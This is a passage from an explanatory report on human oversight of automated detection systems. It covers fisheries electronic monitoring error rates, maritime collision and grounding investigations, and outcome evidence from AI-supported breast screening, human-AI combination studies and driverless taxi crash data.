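The Global Seafood Alliance reports that the system cuts review time "from months to minutes". Most of those months are spent waiting for the vessel to finish its trip and the hard drive to reach a review center. Ending the wait lets an agency act before the fish are sold, but it doesn't by itself reduce the hours reviewers work. The Nature Conservancy doesn't report how many hours reviewers work with and without the system.

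### Undercounting in other systems

A US government evaluation had a larger sample, but its cameras were on reefs off the US Gulf coast, not on fishing vessels. *Efficiency and Accuracy Assessment of an Automated Image Classifier* (Acharya, Guenther and colleagues, 2026) compared a program called VIAME with expert readers on 357 underwater videos. For each of ten commercial species, both recorded the largest number of fish visible in any one frame.

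At its best settings, the program VIAME matched the experts' counts exactly in 62% of 1,900 comparisons. The experts had seen no fish of the species in question in 965 of these, so a program that always reported zero fish would have matched them 51% of the time. When the species was present, VIAME gave the exact number only 33% of the time at the setting that the evaluators examined most closely. It counted 2,472 fish in total, where the experts counted 4,303. Its count was close for red snapper, at 905 against 947, but it counted only 24 of 103 lane snapper.

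The system rarely reported a species that wasn't there, so someone who checked only its positive reports would find little to correct and might conclude that it was reliable. Acharya and colleagues recommend against using its raw output and say it still needs a lot of human work.

The program was also slower than the experts, averaging 167 minutes per video compared with their 36. But it ran on a single graphics processor, and computers can work overnight and in parallel. The evaluators estimate that it could free up 214 hours of expert time over the 357 videos. That is all the time the experts spent on the videos, so the estimate holds only if nobody checks the program's results.

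In Alaska, scientists from the same agency put cameras inside trawl nets to test devices that let salmon escape while keeping pollock in. Their best model found 97% of the fish with 82% accuracy, according to Alaska Native News' *Faster Analysis of Data to Evaluate Bycatch Reduction Efforts in Pollock Fishery*. The dataset notes from NOAA Fisheries give lower averages, 90% and 72%, for this family of models. Pollock outnumbered salmon by six to one in the labelled images, so a figure for all fish may be a poor measure of how well the model finds salmon. The model often mistook herring for salmon, and the scientists have yet to test it on footage with more of the small Chinook salmon that turn up in winter.

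The time saved is easier to believe here. Katherine Wilson, who led the study, told NOAA Fisheries that the models process a tow in hours, whereas people would need days or weeks. Occasionally counting a herring as a salmon also matters less when comparing two net designs than when a skipper's salmon limit depends on the count, if both nets encounter similar numbers of herring.

Vessels in the Mediterranean catch bluefin tuna alive and move them through underwater gates into farm cages. ICCAT, the international commission that sets the quota, relies heavily on video of these transfers to count the fish. *Automation of video footage analysis of bluefin tuna transfers* (Dell, Macdonald and colleagues, 2024) tested software from the company AQ1 on 18 transfers. The software's counts differed from manual ones by 7.8% on average, with differences ranging from 0.15% to 32%. The largest difference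 was in a transfer of densely packed fish in murky water, where people counted 1,119 tuna and the software counted 765.

AQ1 sells the software and also did or reviewed the manual counts. However, Spanish authorities supplied independent measurements of fish from three transfers, taken later at harvest. In all three, the software's estimate of average length was closer to the harvest measurement than the manual estimate was. In the murky transfer, the software was off by 0.1 centimetres and the manual estimate by 17.5, though growth in the farm could account for part of that gap.

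The harvest data also suggest that the software undercounted the fish in that transfer. The authorities measured 892 harvested fish, 127 more than the software had counted going in. Unless some of those fish came from another transfer, the software missed at least 127. The same video still gave an excellent estimate of average length, because that requires only a sample of the fish, while a count has to include every one.

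AQ1's program lets an operator add missed fish and remove false detections. It was about 30 times faster than manual analysis, and in the longest case it took 21 minutes instead of almost 11 hours. The program's times apparently don't include any checking by a person. An operator who wanted to find 354 tuna missing from the count would have to watch the transfer again, which would use up much of the time saved.

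### Full review, random audit or flagged clips

Suppose a 12-hour haul brings up 30 fish. Watching all the footage at eight times normal speed takes 90 minutes. If an agency watches only a random one in ten hauls in full, the average falls to nine minutes per haul. Checking only the clips that the program flagged, at 20 seconds each, takes about ten minutes. The last two methods take about the same time but reveal different errors.

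| | Finds the machine's false detections | Finds the machine's misses | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full review | Yes | Yes, unless the reviewer misses them too | Slow and expensive |
| Random audit | In the sampled hauls | In the sampled hauls | Rare events usually fall outside the sample |
| Flagged clips only | Yes | No | The record can look clean because the program saw nothing |

Australia randomly audits hauls by its eastern tuna and billfish longliners. *The capability of electronic monitoring to measure logbook reporting performance* (Emery, Noreiga et al., 2026) describes a target of 10% of hauls, with at least one per vessel per month. Fishers fill in a logbook for every haul without knowing which ones a reviewer will watch. If a crew fails to record discards on 20 hauls, an audit of one in ten has an 88% chance of including at least one of them, but it has only a 10% chance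 of including the haul if the crew hides a single dead turtle.

The same kind of audit can measure a program's miss rate if the reviewer watches the haul before seeing what the program found. One haul of 30 fish isn't enough, because a program with a 6% miss rate would miss only about two of them. Telling a 6% miss rate from a 10% one takes at least 320 fish, or 11 such hauls.

The best use of a limited budget is probably to do a quick check of every flagged clip that could lead to a penalty and a full review of a few hauls chosen at random. If reviewers spend all their time on flagged clips, the agency can't tell if the program gets worse at finding fish, for example after someone moves a camera. The Nature Conservancy's system would catch that particular fault because it checks the camera's angle every 20 minutes.

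### Reviewers disagree too

All of these error rates are calculated as if a person's count were correct. Stahl and Carnes tested that assumption by having three reviewers watch the same 30 hauls. All three had worked as observers on Hawaiian longliners, and their counts of retained fish were almost identical to those of the observer on board. For discards, the observer's count averaged 10% to 51% higher than the reviewer's, depending on the reviewer. Crews often cut sharks loose before the sharks come into view, and spotting a discard can depend on noticing how a crew member's hands move.

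The two worst misses came at the slowest playback speed. One reviewer missed a leatherback turtle in the footage, and another missed a dolphin. The sensors showed that the gear had stopped, so the reviewers assumed the crew were fixing a tangle and skipped ahead. The crew had actually stopped to free the animals. The sensor data had the same effect as a program that flags nothing, because the reviewers took it to mean there was nothing to see.

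In a summary, NOAA Fisheries says the study found eight times normal speed to be optimal. Stahl and Carnes were more cautious in the study itself, because a contractor had delivered incomplete data and they thought differences between trips and reviewers might be larger than those between speeds.

The experts in the VIAME evaluation seem to agree much better, since second readers confirmed 97% of the counts they checked. But the second readers knew someone had already read the video. People who expect a count to be right may look less hard for errors, so this figure probably overstates how well two independent readers would agree. In the Australian program, a second analyst reviews about a tenth of the audited hauls, but the contractor keeps the results internal. Publishing them would be an easy way to show how much a fisher should trust a reviewer's count.

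Cameras also limit what reviewers can find. *Development of smart electronic observation onboard technologies for more sustainable fisheries management* (Barreiro, Abad and colleagues, 2025) compared video with observers' records from the same Spanish hauls. Agreement on numbers was 90% for cuttlefish in small-boat nets but 55% for mackerel in trawls. In Hawaii, three albatrosses that the observer recorded never appeared on video.

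If two people review the same footage independently, the overlap in what they find can be used to estimate how many fish both missed. Suppose one finds 90 fish, the other finds 80, and 75 are the same fish. The second reviewer found five-sixths of the first one's fish, so their 80 should be about five-sixths of the total, or 96. Together they found 95, so both missed about one. This estimate is too low if some fish are hard for everyone to see, as discards usually are.

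A program can act as a second reviewer of the footage. In The Nature Conservancy's test, the program found seven catches that the Bureau Veritas experts had missed in about 90 hours of footage. The experts may have missed more, since the test could identify only the misses that the program detected. In *CatchMonitor*, French, Mackiewicz and colleagues (2026) measured how much several experts differed when counting discards on trawler footage, and used that variation as the benchmark for their program. This seems fairer than scoring a program against one person's count, although it cannot account for fish that all the experts miss.

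### When a false detection becomes an accusation

A false detection on a fishing vessel can cost the skipper money. An inspection may delay the sale of the catch, and a charge brings legal costs even if the court dismisses it. The Nature Conservancy also hopes seafood buyers will use the reports, so a skipper could lose a customer over an unchecked error without any official decision.

The program makes enough errors for this to matter. If a fishery banned discards and its agency opened a case for every deck discard the program reported, 57% of the cases would be unfounded at the trial's error rate. The share of false reports can be even higher for rare species. If one retained fish in 10,000 is a protected shark, and the program mislabels one ordinary fish in 1,000 as such a shark, at least ten out of 11 reports will be false. Reviewers are most useful here, because rejecting a false report,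 such as a clip of a rubber boot, takes seconds and may spare someone an investigation.

A clip is weaker evidence of what the crew did, because it shows the moment an animal crosses the edge of the deck and the tracker stops following the animal after a set number of frames. If the crew bring a shark aboard to remove the hook and release the shark ten minutes later, the program may record it as kept, and the clip will appear to confirm this. Before an agency brings a charge, a second reviewer who hasn't seen the first verdict should watch the full footage, and the skipper should be able to see it too.

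A mismatch between the video and the logbook doesn't prove dishonesty either. Emery and colleagues compared the two on 2,226 Australian hauls without assuming either was correct. For retained tuna and billfish, average counts differed by 6% or less. For most of these species, fishers reported more discards than the reviewers saw. A few vessels reported no discards although reviewers had seen some, which is a much better reason to investigate. The Australian authority regularly sends vessels feedback on such differences and refers apparent breaches, such as gross misreporting or switching off the cameras, to its compliance team.

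Some fishers object to the monitoring itself, as a NOAA social scientist explains in Marketplace's *When fisheries monitoring raises surveillance concerns* (2026). But missed violations also harm skippers who stay within the quota, because they compete with those who don't and depend on the same fish.

Errors may also fall unevenly across a fleet. A vessel with a badly placed camera can produce the same false detection on every trip. If its risk score rises, reviewers will watch more of its footage and find more real faults than on vessels they rarely check, which makes the score look justified. On small boats, shutting off the power at night leaves gaps in the data, and the risk score treats some technical gaps as a warning sign. The designers gave technical faults a low weight for this reason, but a skipper who is only saving his battery could still move up the inspection list.

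## What accident investigations show

Anyone can check a reviewer's catch count by replaying the footage, but a watchkeeper's decisions leave less evidence unless there is an accident. Investigators then piece together who was on the bridge, which alarms were on and what each person believed was happening. Their reports are the most detailed accounts of how oversight fails on real vessels.

Accident reports can't show how often oversight succeeds. If officers stop 99 bad manoeuvres out of 100, investigators hear only about the other one, and someone who reads only their reports might conclude that officers always react too late. Automatic turns that prevent collisions don't lead to reports either. So accident reports can show that an arrangement can fail, and how, but they can't show which arrangement is safest.

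Investigators occasionally examine a lapse that ended without an accident, but nobody knows how many officers doze off on watch and wake in time. *MV Kairit Near-grounding in Danish territorial waters* (2025), by Malta's Marine Safety Investigation Unit, describes a cargo ship bound for England in October 2024. The chief officer had been on watch since midnight. Around five in the morning, the officer sent a seaman on a routine safety check, then fell asleep in a chair, and the ship nearly ran aground.

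Investigators can have little evidence to work with, even after a serious accident. When the cargo ships Verity and Polesie collided in 2023, Verity sank in less than five minutes and five of its crew died. Verity had no voyage data recorder, the ship's equivalent of an aircraft's black box. The Maritime Executive reports that the lack of a recorder, the deaths of key witnesses and restrictions on interviews kept Britain's Marine Accident Investigation Branch (MAIB) from fully exploring why Polesie's watchkeeper acted as they did.

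Investigators also rarely say what would have happened with different equipment. In one exception, the MAIB thought a working watch alarm had a good chance of waking an exhausted skipper. The other claims below about what an alert, a human veto or automatic avoidance would have changed are inferences from the facts that investigators established.

### A drone boat on Lake Erie

At about 7:12 pm on 10 August 2024, a 45-foot motor boat travelling at about 20 knots ran over an uncrewed research vessel that was holding its position about five nautical miles off Monroe, Michigan. The vessel, a SeaTrac SP-48, was 15.7 feet long and shaped like a surfboard. It belonged to the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which was using it to sample water for harmful algae.

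The impact threw the boat's operator to the deck and left him with minor injuries. He stopped both engines and called for a tow. The drone had broken up under the hull and fouled one propeller. Repairing the boat would cost about $100,000, and the drone, worth about $186,000, was a total loss.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its findings in October 2026 as report MIR-26-32. A pilot working from home was in charge of the drone, according to The Maritime Executive's *NTSB Calls for Better Regulation of USV Navigational Safety* (2026). The drone's navigation cameras and video recording were off.

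*NTSB Calls for New Rules for Uncrewed Vessels After Lake Erie Collision* (Schuler, 2026) reports that the drone, in its "adapted hold" mode, automatically returned to preset waypoints whenever it drifted outside a 150-foot radius. It couldn't assess nearby traffic or move out of the way. The NTSB found that the pilot's passive monitoring wasn't enough in an area that recreational boats use regularly. Investigators concluded that the drone effectively had no proper lookout.

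Soon after the accident, NOAA said that someone monitored the drone remotely every 20 minutes, according to Marine Industry News' *Collision between a boat and uncrewed vessel raises safety concerns*. A boat at 20 knots covers 6.7 nautical miles in that time, so it could be out of sight at one check and hit the drone before the next.

The boat's operator had little chance of preventing the collision himself. Only about a foot of the drone's hull showed above the water, in three-foot waves, an hour before sunset. Its fibreglass would have returned little radar echo, and it had no horn. It was reportedly broadcasting on AIS, but the motor boat had no AIS, radar or chart plotter running, which is legal for a boat of that size. The operator had six decades of boating experience and had taken safety courses several times. The NTSB concluded that he couldn't avoid the drone because he couldn't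 easily perceive it.

A person was responsible for the drone throughout, but nobody was looking out for traffic. The hold mode kept the vessel in place, which is only one part of a watchkeeper's job. The pilot still had to do the rest, without the camera picture needed for it.

Swanson (2026), in *Lake Erie Accident Report Faults ‘Uncrewed Vessel’ Watchstanding*, lists the NTSB's six recommendations:

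- The US Coast Guard should establish national safety standards for uncrewed vessels, including visibility and collision avoidance.
- The Coast Guard should put those standards into federal regulations.
- NOAA should require its uncrewed vessels to be sufficiently visible to other boaters where they operate.
- NOAA should test whether other boaters can in fact detect them.
- NOAA should require remote monitoring that suits each vessel's actual autonomy, operating mode and location.
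- SeaTrac should redesign the SP-48 to make it more visible, as far as practicable.

The fifth recommendation matters most for dividing work between person and machine. A vessel that can detect traffic and move aside may need only occasional checks, while one that can only hold its position needs someone watching the traffic continuously, though both may be called "autonomous". The Coast Guard may take a while to act on its share of the recommendations. It drafted guidance on uncrewed vessels in 2020 and an internal instruction in 2021, but had published neither when the NTSB finished its report.

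A veto would have made no difference, since the pilot could already have intervened but didn't know there was a reason to. An alert might have helped if the cameras had been on. If the system had detected the boat one kilometre away, the pilot would have had 97 seconds to respond. The pilot couldn't have sounded a horn, and Swanson reports that the boat's operator wasn't monitoring the radio, so the pilot could only have moved the drone. Moving it ten metres to one side would probably have been enough. Even at two knots, that would have taken about ten seconds, plus the time to get moving.

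Automatic avoidance could have made the same small move without waiting for the pilot to look at the screen. But waves would often hide an approaching boat from a camera so close to the water, and a drone that moved at the wrong moment could put itself in the boat's path. Making the drone easier to see is more dependable, because it helps every boater who is looking ahead.

A bright flag or light would not help every time. *Collision between an uncrewed surface vessel (USV) and a crew transfer vessel*, from the British confidential reporting programme CHIRP, describes a similar accident. A boat carrying wind-farm workers was reportedly heading into the sun's reflection when it struck a low uncrewed vessel, which sank immediately. A flag or light might have been just as hard to see in that glare.

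### Asleep with the autopilot on

Several recent MAIB investigations concern fishing skippers who fell asleep while alone on watch. Their boats hit rocks rather than other vessels, but a skipper who is asleep cannot act to avoid a collision either.

MAIB's *Grounding and subsequent loss of the fishing vessel Crystal Stream (LH 147)* (2026) describes the end of a long working week on a 16-metre wooden prawn trawler in western Scotland. The skipper had rested for just over four hours in the previous 24 and just over 24 hours in six days. British rules entitle fishing crews to at least ten hours of rest in any 24. The skipper drank coffee, kept the wheelhouse windows open and moved around to stay awake. At about 10 pm on 5 June 2025, a deckhand offered to take the watch, but the skipper declined.

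The crew hauled the last nets at 11:15 pm and began sorting the catch on deck. The skipper set off for harbour at about seven knots and fell asleep, with the autopilot holding a compass heading. At about 11:45, the deckhand saw that the boat was passing its home harbour and assumed the skipper had decided to do another tow. Shortly after midnight, the boat struck an underwater obstruction. The impact woke the skipper, who beached the flooding boat on an island. All four people aboard got ashore, but the boat was a total loss.

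Crystal Stream's watch alarm wasn't operating. Switching on the autopilot didn't activate it, although official guidance strongly recommends that autopilots on fishing vessels include such an alarm. By the MAIB's timeline, the skipper was already asleep when the boat passed the harbour, about 20 minutes before the impact. An alarm set to sound every ten minutes would have gone off at least once in that time. If it had also sounded on deck, it would have reached people who were awake and could have gone to the wheelhouse.

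A lookout camera would have been less use here, since it can't see a rock under water. A system that compared the boat's position with the chart could have given a warning, if the chart showed the obstruction. The autopilot couldn't have steered around it, because it had no link to the chart plotter and only followed the heading. In light winds, it might have been enough for the boat to just slow down or stop automatically when nobody answered the alarm.

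Four months later, Silver Cloud II ran onto rocks near Lochinver at 2:38 am after its skipper, who was ill and short of rest, fell asleep on watch. The three people aboard were unhurt, but they lost the boat. In Fish Focus' *Grounding and subsequent loss of the fishing vessel Silver Cloud II*, the summary by the Marine Accident Investigation Branch (MAIB) lists lone watchkeeping and "ineffective watch alarm arrangements" among the key safety issues. Another boat, Sustain, had no watch alarm when it grounded in 2023. The MAIB noted that the vessel's risk assessment had identified the danger of a tired watchkeeper, but that nobody had put the precautions into practice.

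These accidents aren't evidence that working watch alarms are ineffective, since skippers whom an alarm wakes in time never appear in the reports. They do suggest a difficulty for AI detection on the same three boats, none of which had an effective watch alarm at the time, even though it is about the simplest safety device in a wheelhouse. Skippers might be even quicker to switch off a camera that gives a dozen false alarms a night. Making a device come on with the autopilot would probably help a tired skipper more than improving its detection rate.

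### A trawler on the tanker's radar

On 25 April 2024, the 274-metre tanker Apache collided with the 9.9-metre trawler Serinah in the Firth of Clyde, although visibility was good and the trawler appeared on the tanker's radar. Apache was carrying 129,000 tonnes of crude oil and preparing to pick up a pilot. Serinah was towing its gear in clockwise circles to fish a depression in the seabed, according to Baird Maritime's *Assumptions led to tanker and trawler collision in Firth of Clyde*.

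The tanker's officers knew they had to give way, but the Marine Accident Investigation Branch found that they were used to small fishing vessels moving clear at the last minute. *Tanker-Trawler Collision MAIB Report*, a post on a seafarers' forum, describes the final minutes. With the vessels 0.8 nautical miles apart, a deckhand on Serinah put the helm hard over, but the towed gear prevented a tighter turn. The tanker's master asked the second officer what the trawler was doing. The second officer didn't think it would try to cross their bow, and Apache kept its course and speed.

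The trawler sank rapidly and all three crew went into the water. Two soon climbed into the liferaft, and rescuers reached the skipper after about 15 minutes. None was injured. MAIB's *Collision between the crude oil tanker Apache and the stern trawler Serinah* (2026) says that the trawler's crew had no formal navigation training and so were unaware of their responsibilities. The tanker's officers were trained and experienced.

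The officers already knew a boat was ahead, so an alert about its presence would have given them no new information. A warning based on the closest point of approach might not have been much better, because the predicted passing distance keeps changing when a trawler circles. The warning could have come and gone several times, making it easy to dismiss. A recommendation to turn, with a reminder that the trawler was towing and couldn't easily move, might have challenged the officers' assumption more directly.

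This accident is a good argument for letting the machine act. With supervised autonomy, the tanker would have turned unless someone cancelled the turn, and the MAIB says there was plenty of room to act early. The officers could still have cancelled, since they expected the trawler to get out of the way, but they would have had to deliberately stop a turn that the rules required, rather than simply not make one. With full autonomy, the tanker would also have turned for all the trawlers that would have moved clear by themselves, but the rules require those turns anyway.

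The system would have had to recognise that Serinah was fishing and find a turn that was safe for the tanker. The accident provides no evidence that a real system would have done both. The MAIB recommended compulsory navigation training for people who keep watch on commercial fishing vessels between 7 and 16.5 metres long.

An alert is more useful when people on the bridge are awake but haven't noticed a boat. In a fatal collision off Puerto Rico in 2022, the US Coast Guard cutter Winslow Griesser struck the small fishing boat Desakata. The cutter's bridge crew didn't know they had hit anything until someone saw wreckage floating past. NTSB's *Inadequate Lookout Leads to Collision Between Coast Guard Cutter and Small Boat* (2023) attributes the collision to a poor lookout on both vessels and encourages small boats to carry radar reflectors.

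It was early afternoon, so a daylight camera might well have detected the boat, and an alert could have prompted the crew to look. It is hard to say more because the cutter had no voyage data recorder and, according to National Fisherman, three key crew members, including the commander and the officer of the deck, declined to speak to investigators.

In a fatal collision in Texas, a ship hit a vessel called Miss Peggy two minutes and 16 seconds after a phone call ended between the pilot directing the ship and another person. According to NTSB's *Cellphone Use and Lack of Proper Lookout Leads to Fatal Vessel Collision*, the distraction left the pilot unaware of the other vessel. An alert during the call might have prevented the collision, since the pilot was awake and able to act on it. The NTSB recommended banning the personal use of phones and similar devices by anyone directing a vessel.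 A ban would also protect against collisions with boats that a detector would miss.

### Solong and the anchored tanker

Crews can also fail to notice, or at least to avoid, much larger ships. At 9:47 am on 10 March 2025, the container ship Solong hit the tanker Stena Immaculate, which had been at anchor off the Humber estuary in eastern England since the previous evening. The collision breached one of the tanker's cargo tanks, and aviation fuel poured into the sea and onto Solong's bow, where it caught fire. Mark Pernia, a seaman on Solong, is missing and presumed dead.

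According to the MAIB's interim findings, reported by Marine Industry News, Solong turned onto a heading of 150 degrees at about 1:30 am and, apart from a minor deviation at 3:45, kept to it until the collision more than eight hours later. The master returned to watch at 7 am and was alone on the bridge from then on. The ship was travelling at about 16 knots. Visibility was patchy, between 0.25 and 2 nautical miles. Neither ship had a dedicated lookout on the bridge, according to the investigators' findings quoted by gCaptain.

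Crowley, the tanker's operator, responded that watch requirements differ for vessels at anchor, according to The Maritime Executive. David McFarlane, a marine safety consultant quoted in News Sniffer's *'Radical rethink needed' over ship lookouts after North Sea crash*, said that every vessel has to keep a proper lookout, whether or not it is moving. An attentive lookout on Stena Immaculate could have radioed Solong or sounded the ship's horn. But an anchored tanker can't get out of the way within a few minutes, so someone on Solong would still have had to act to prevent the collision.

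A lookout on Solong relying on eyesight would have had between 56 seconds and seven and a half minutes of warning, depending on where the fog was thickest. Radar could have picked up the tanker much earlier, at 12 nautical miles, when Solong was still 45 minutes away, so an ordinary radar alarm should have been able to warn of the danger without an AI camera.

Whether an alarm would have changed anything depends on what the master was doing, and the interim findings don't explain why he failed to act. A loud alarm can wake someone or interrupt a distraction, but it can't help if the person has switched it off or collapsed. McFarlane pointed out that cargo ships have a bridge watch alarm designed to alert others if the officer doesn't respond, so a second person could have stepped in. The MAIB's remark about watchkeepers' reluctance to use alert functions was general and doesn't establish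 that anyone had disabled an alarm on Solong.

Automatic avoidance looks more promising in the Solong accident than in any of the others, though a system that waited for consent would again have depended on the master. A five-degree turn from six nautical miles away would have taken Solong about half a nautical mile clear of the tanker. The system would also have had to check for other anchored ships, but none of them would have been moving. The usual objection to an automatic turn is that the system might wrongly predict what the other vessel will do, which hardly applies to a ship at anchor. But avoiding a 180-metre tanker that shows clearly on radar is weak evidence that the same system would avoid a wooden fishing boat.

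### An autopilot that nobody knew was on

On 5 October 2024, the New Zealand navy ship HMNZS Manawanui was surveying a reef off Samoa with 75 people on board. Shortly before the accident, it was about half a nautical mile south of the reef and heading towards it at six knots, according to DCN. The crew were preparing to turn away and moved the controls for the azimuth thrusters, propulsion units that rotate to steer the ship, but the ship didn't respond.

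The controls had no effect because the autopilot was still engaged, according to gCaptain. The crew didn't realise this and thought the thruster controls had failed. New Zealand's defence force (NZDF, 2024) attributed the grounding directly to a series of human errors that left the autopilot on. The ship ran onto the reef at 11 knots and travelled another 365 metres, Newstalk ZB reports. Everyone survived, but the ship sank the next day.

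At six knots, the crew of HMNZS Manawanui had five minutes before reaching the reef, and less as the ship sped up. According to The Maritime Executive, they didn't check whether they had manual control and took more than ten minutes to regain it, by which time the ship was aground. NZDF's *Final Court of Inquiry into HMNZS Manawanui grounding and sinking in Samoa* (2025), published in April, lists 12 contributing factors beyond the direct causes, including deficiencies in training.

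The crew needed to know that the autopilot was steering the ship. They didn't need a detector to tell them about the reef, because they had come to survey it. A warning such as "autopilot engaged" when someone moved a disconnected control would probably have given them the right explanation within seconds. A conventional autopilot caused this confusion, and a system that switches between several modes by itself would give a crew more opportunities to make the same mistake.

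This accident also shows how a human veto can fail. People on the bridge were awake, saw the danger and tried to steer away, but the machine kept control because they hadn't disengaged it first. Christensen and colleagues' ferry joystick would avoid this problem because it starts the handover as soon as the operator moves it. However, someone who knocks the joystick could take control unintentionally.

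Automatic avoidance might have turned the ship away from the reef, but a survey vessel has to work close to shallow water. Repeated turns would interfere with the survey, and the crew might well have switched the system off before they started. A better safeguard for this kind of ship would be drills in which the crew practise regaining control without being told beforehand which mode the ship is in.

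## Outcome studies from medicine and road traffic

Nobody appears to have published a randomised or controlled study at sea that compares collisions, deaths or whale strikes with and without human oversight of AI detections. The nearest comparison, between two fast ferries, tested a human whale observer, and its result depended on a single collision. Medicine and road traffic have much better outcome data, because hospitals screen hundreds of thousands of women and police forces record crashes in similar numbers. It is less clear how much of this data applies to ships.

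### A screening trial with 106,000 women

In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues randomly assigned 105,934 women to this routine or to AI-supported screening (*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, 2026).

In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, the AI scored each mammogram in its group from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The AI also helped the radiologists find suspicious areas. The AI therefore set the number of readers, but radiologists read every mammogram and decided which women to call back. The equivalent on a ship would be one officer always on watch and a program that calls a second when the traffic looks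 difficult.

With AI support, screening found 80.5% of the cancers, compared with 73.8% without it. In both groups, 1.5% of the women without cancer had a false alarm. Interval cancers, which appear between screenings, were 12% less common with AI support (1.55 per thousand women, compared with 1.76). But the plausible range runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, so this difference could be due to chance. The researchers aimed only to rule out an increase of more than 20%, which they narrowly did.

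The higher detection rate should therefore be interpreted carefully. The published rates imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without, a difference of 76, while the number of interval cancers differed by only about 11. Some of the other 65 would presumably have been found at a later screening, and finding them early may have helped those women. Others may have been growing too slowly ever to do harm. A lookout camera could similarly find many more boats, most of which would have passed clear anyway.

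No group in the trial had AI alone, so the results can't show what the radiologists added. The study of program versions, which looked back at past mammograms, provides some indirect evidence. The version used in the Swedish trial gave the top score to 87% of the cancers that screening had found. A hospital that let the program clear every mammogram with a lower score by itself would have missed the other 13%. But the program also gave the top score to 45% of the interval cancers, which the original screening had missed. The radiologists and the program thus made partly different mistakes, and combining two imperfect observers helps most when their mistakes differ.

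*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports a more direct comparison from Britain, in which researchers ran Google's program on 115,973 past mammograms. The program found 54.1% of the cancers, and the first human reader found 43.7%. Both figures are well below the Swedish ones, probably because the researchers followed the women for 39 months and so counted more cancers that appeared later. The program also raised more false alarms, 5.7% against 4.8%, so part of its advantage came from a lower threshold. Its d′ was about 1.7 and the reader's about 1.5. At the reader's false-alarm rate, the program would still have found more cancers than the reader, roughly 51%.

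Radiologists can also read the images first and use AI as a check afterwards. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a study by Dembrower and colleagues in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's risk score was above a set level, the mammogram went to a group discussion even when neither radiologist had flagged it. This worked better than conventional reading. The radiologists formed their own view first, as Kunar's students did when they searched before seeing the boxes, but the radiologists couldn't skip the second look.

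### When people and AI do better together

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, finds the strongest evidence of benefit for detection tasks in breast screening and colonoscopy, where researchers have tested AI in randomised trials. Average results across many kinds of task are less encouraging.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The experiments provided 370 measurements of how people, AI and the two together performed on the same task. The paper expressed each difference as Hedges' g, the gap between two averages in standard deviations.

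| Combination of person and AI, compared with | Average difference (g) |
|---|---|
| The person alone | +0.64 |
| The better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The better of the two, in decision tasks | −0.27 |
| The better of the two, in creative tasks | +0.19 (could be chance) |
| The better of the two, when the person was stronger | +0.46 |
| The better of the two, when the AI was stronger | −0.54 |

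Creative tasks, such as writing a text, have little to do with keeping a lookout. Choosing whether to turn is a decision task, and in decision tasks humans and AI together usually did worse than the better of the two alone.

The last two rows matter more for ships. One team that Vaccaro and colleagues cite used the same setup for several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and the two together 69%. In classifying birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with its help. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine. In more than 95% of the systems they studied, the person made the final decision.

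On a ship's bridge, whether the officer or the AI system performs better can change within an hour. An officer may judge a crowded harbour better than any program by day, then detect less than a thermal camera after dark. A rule that always gives the same one the final decision would suit only part of the voyage. Only three of the 106 experiments divided a task in advance so that the human and the AI each did the part they were better at. These showed a small average gain, but three experiments are too few to rule out chance.

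The comparison is slightly biased against combinations. When two partners are about equally good, the one that scores higher in an experiment has probably had some luck, and the combination has to beat that inflated score. This can't explain a loss as large as 0.54, but it could account for some of the overall average. The results also varied enormously between experiments, so the average is a poor prediction for any particular system.

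*Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on how people supervise AI, notes that Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall loss or gain when they looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023, an improvement on earlier research. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), an automated update of the same meta-analysis, again finds a loss. On average, people with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.35, but better than people alone, by 0.53.

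The update includes 1,955 comparisons with people alone, but only 171 of them, or 9%, also tested the AI alone. Most research on working with AI therefore measures whether the machine helps the person. Much less of it measures whether adding a person improves on the machine alone, which an owner needs to know before paying an officer to supervise an autopilot. The Swedish trial didn't test the AI alone either.

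### Cars with nobody at the wheel

Driverless taxis offer the best outcome data on machines that act alone in traffic. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared Waymo's driverless taxis with human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. The three researchers work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body that insurers fund. Waymo's taxis covered about 50 million miles without a driver between 2021 and 2024, and people drove about 222 billion miles in the same areas. The researchers left out motorways, which the taxis didn't use at the time.

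The taxis had 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the human drivers' 4.06. Their crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin, where there were few data, the taxis did slightly worse than the human drivers. The taxis ran into the vehicle ahead only twice in 50 million miles.

Waymo has to report scrapes that no ordinary driver would mention to the police, so the researchers read each crash description and excluded those that a reasonable person would not have reported. They kept the doubtful cases, which works against Waymo in the comparison. The taxis were safer than the human drivers overall, but that group includes drunk and distracted drivers, so the taxis were not necessarily safer than a sober, attentive driver. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human drivers'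 crashes, which suggests that the taxis spent more of their time on slow streets.

Teoh and colleagues also found 81% fewer injury crashes, but about half of the taxis that crashed had no occupants who could be injured. None of the taxis had a fatal crash. Human drivers would be expected to have about 1.1 fatal crashes over the same distance, so a fleet no safer than human drivers would have about a one-in-three chance of having none.

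Company researchers reached similar conclusions in a peer-reviewed paper, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), which covers 56.7 million miles. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) reports that the study found its largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Jang compared the mix of crash types instead of the rate, so the analysis could include companies that don't publish their mileage. Single-vehicle crashes made up a much smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones. This would be consistent with driverless systems not falling asleep, although the share doesn't measure how often such crashes happen.

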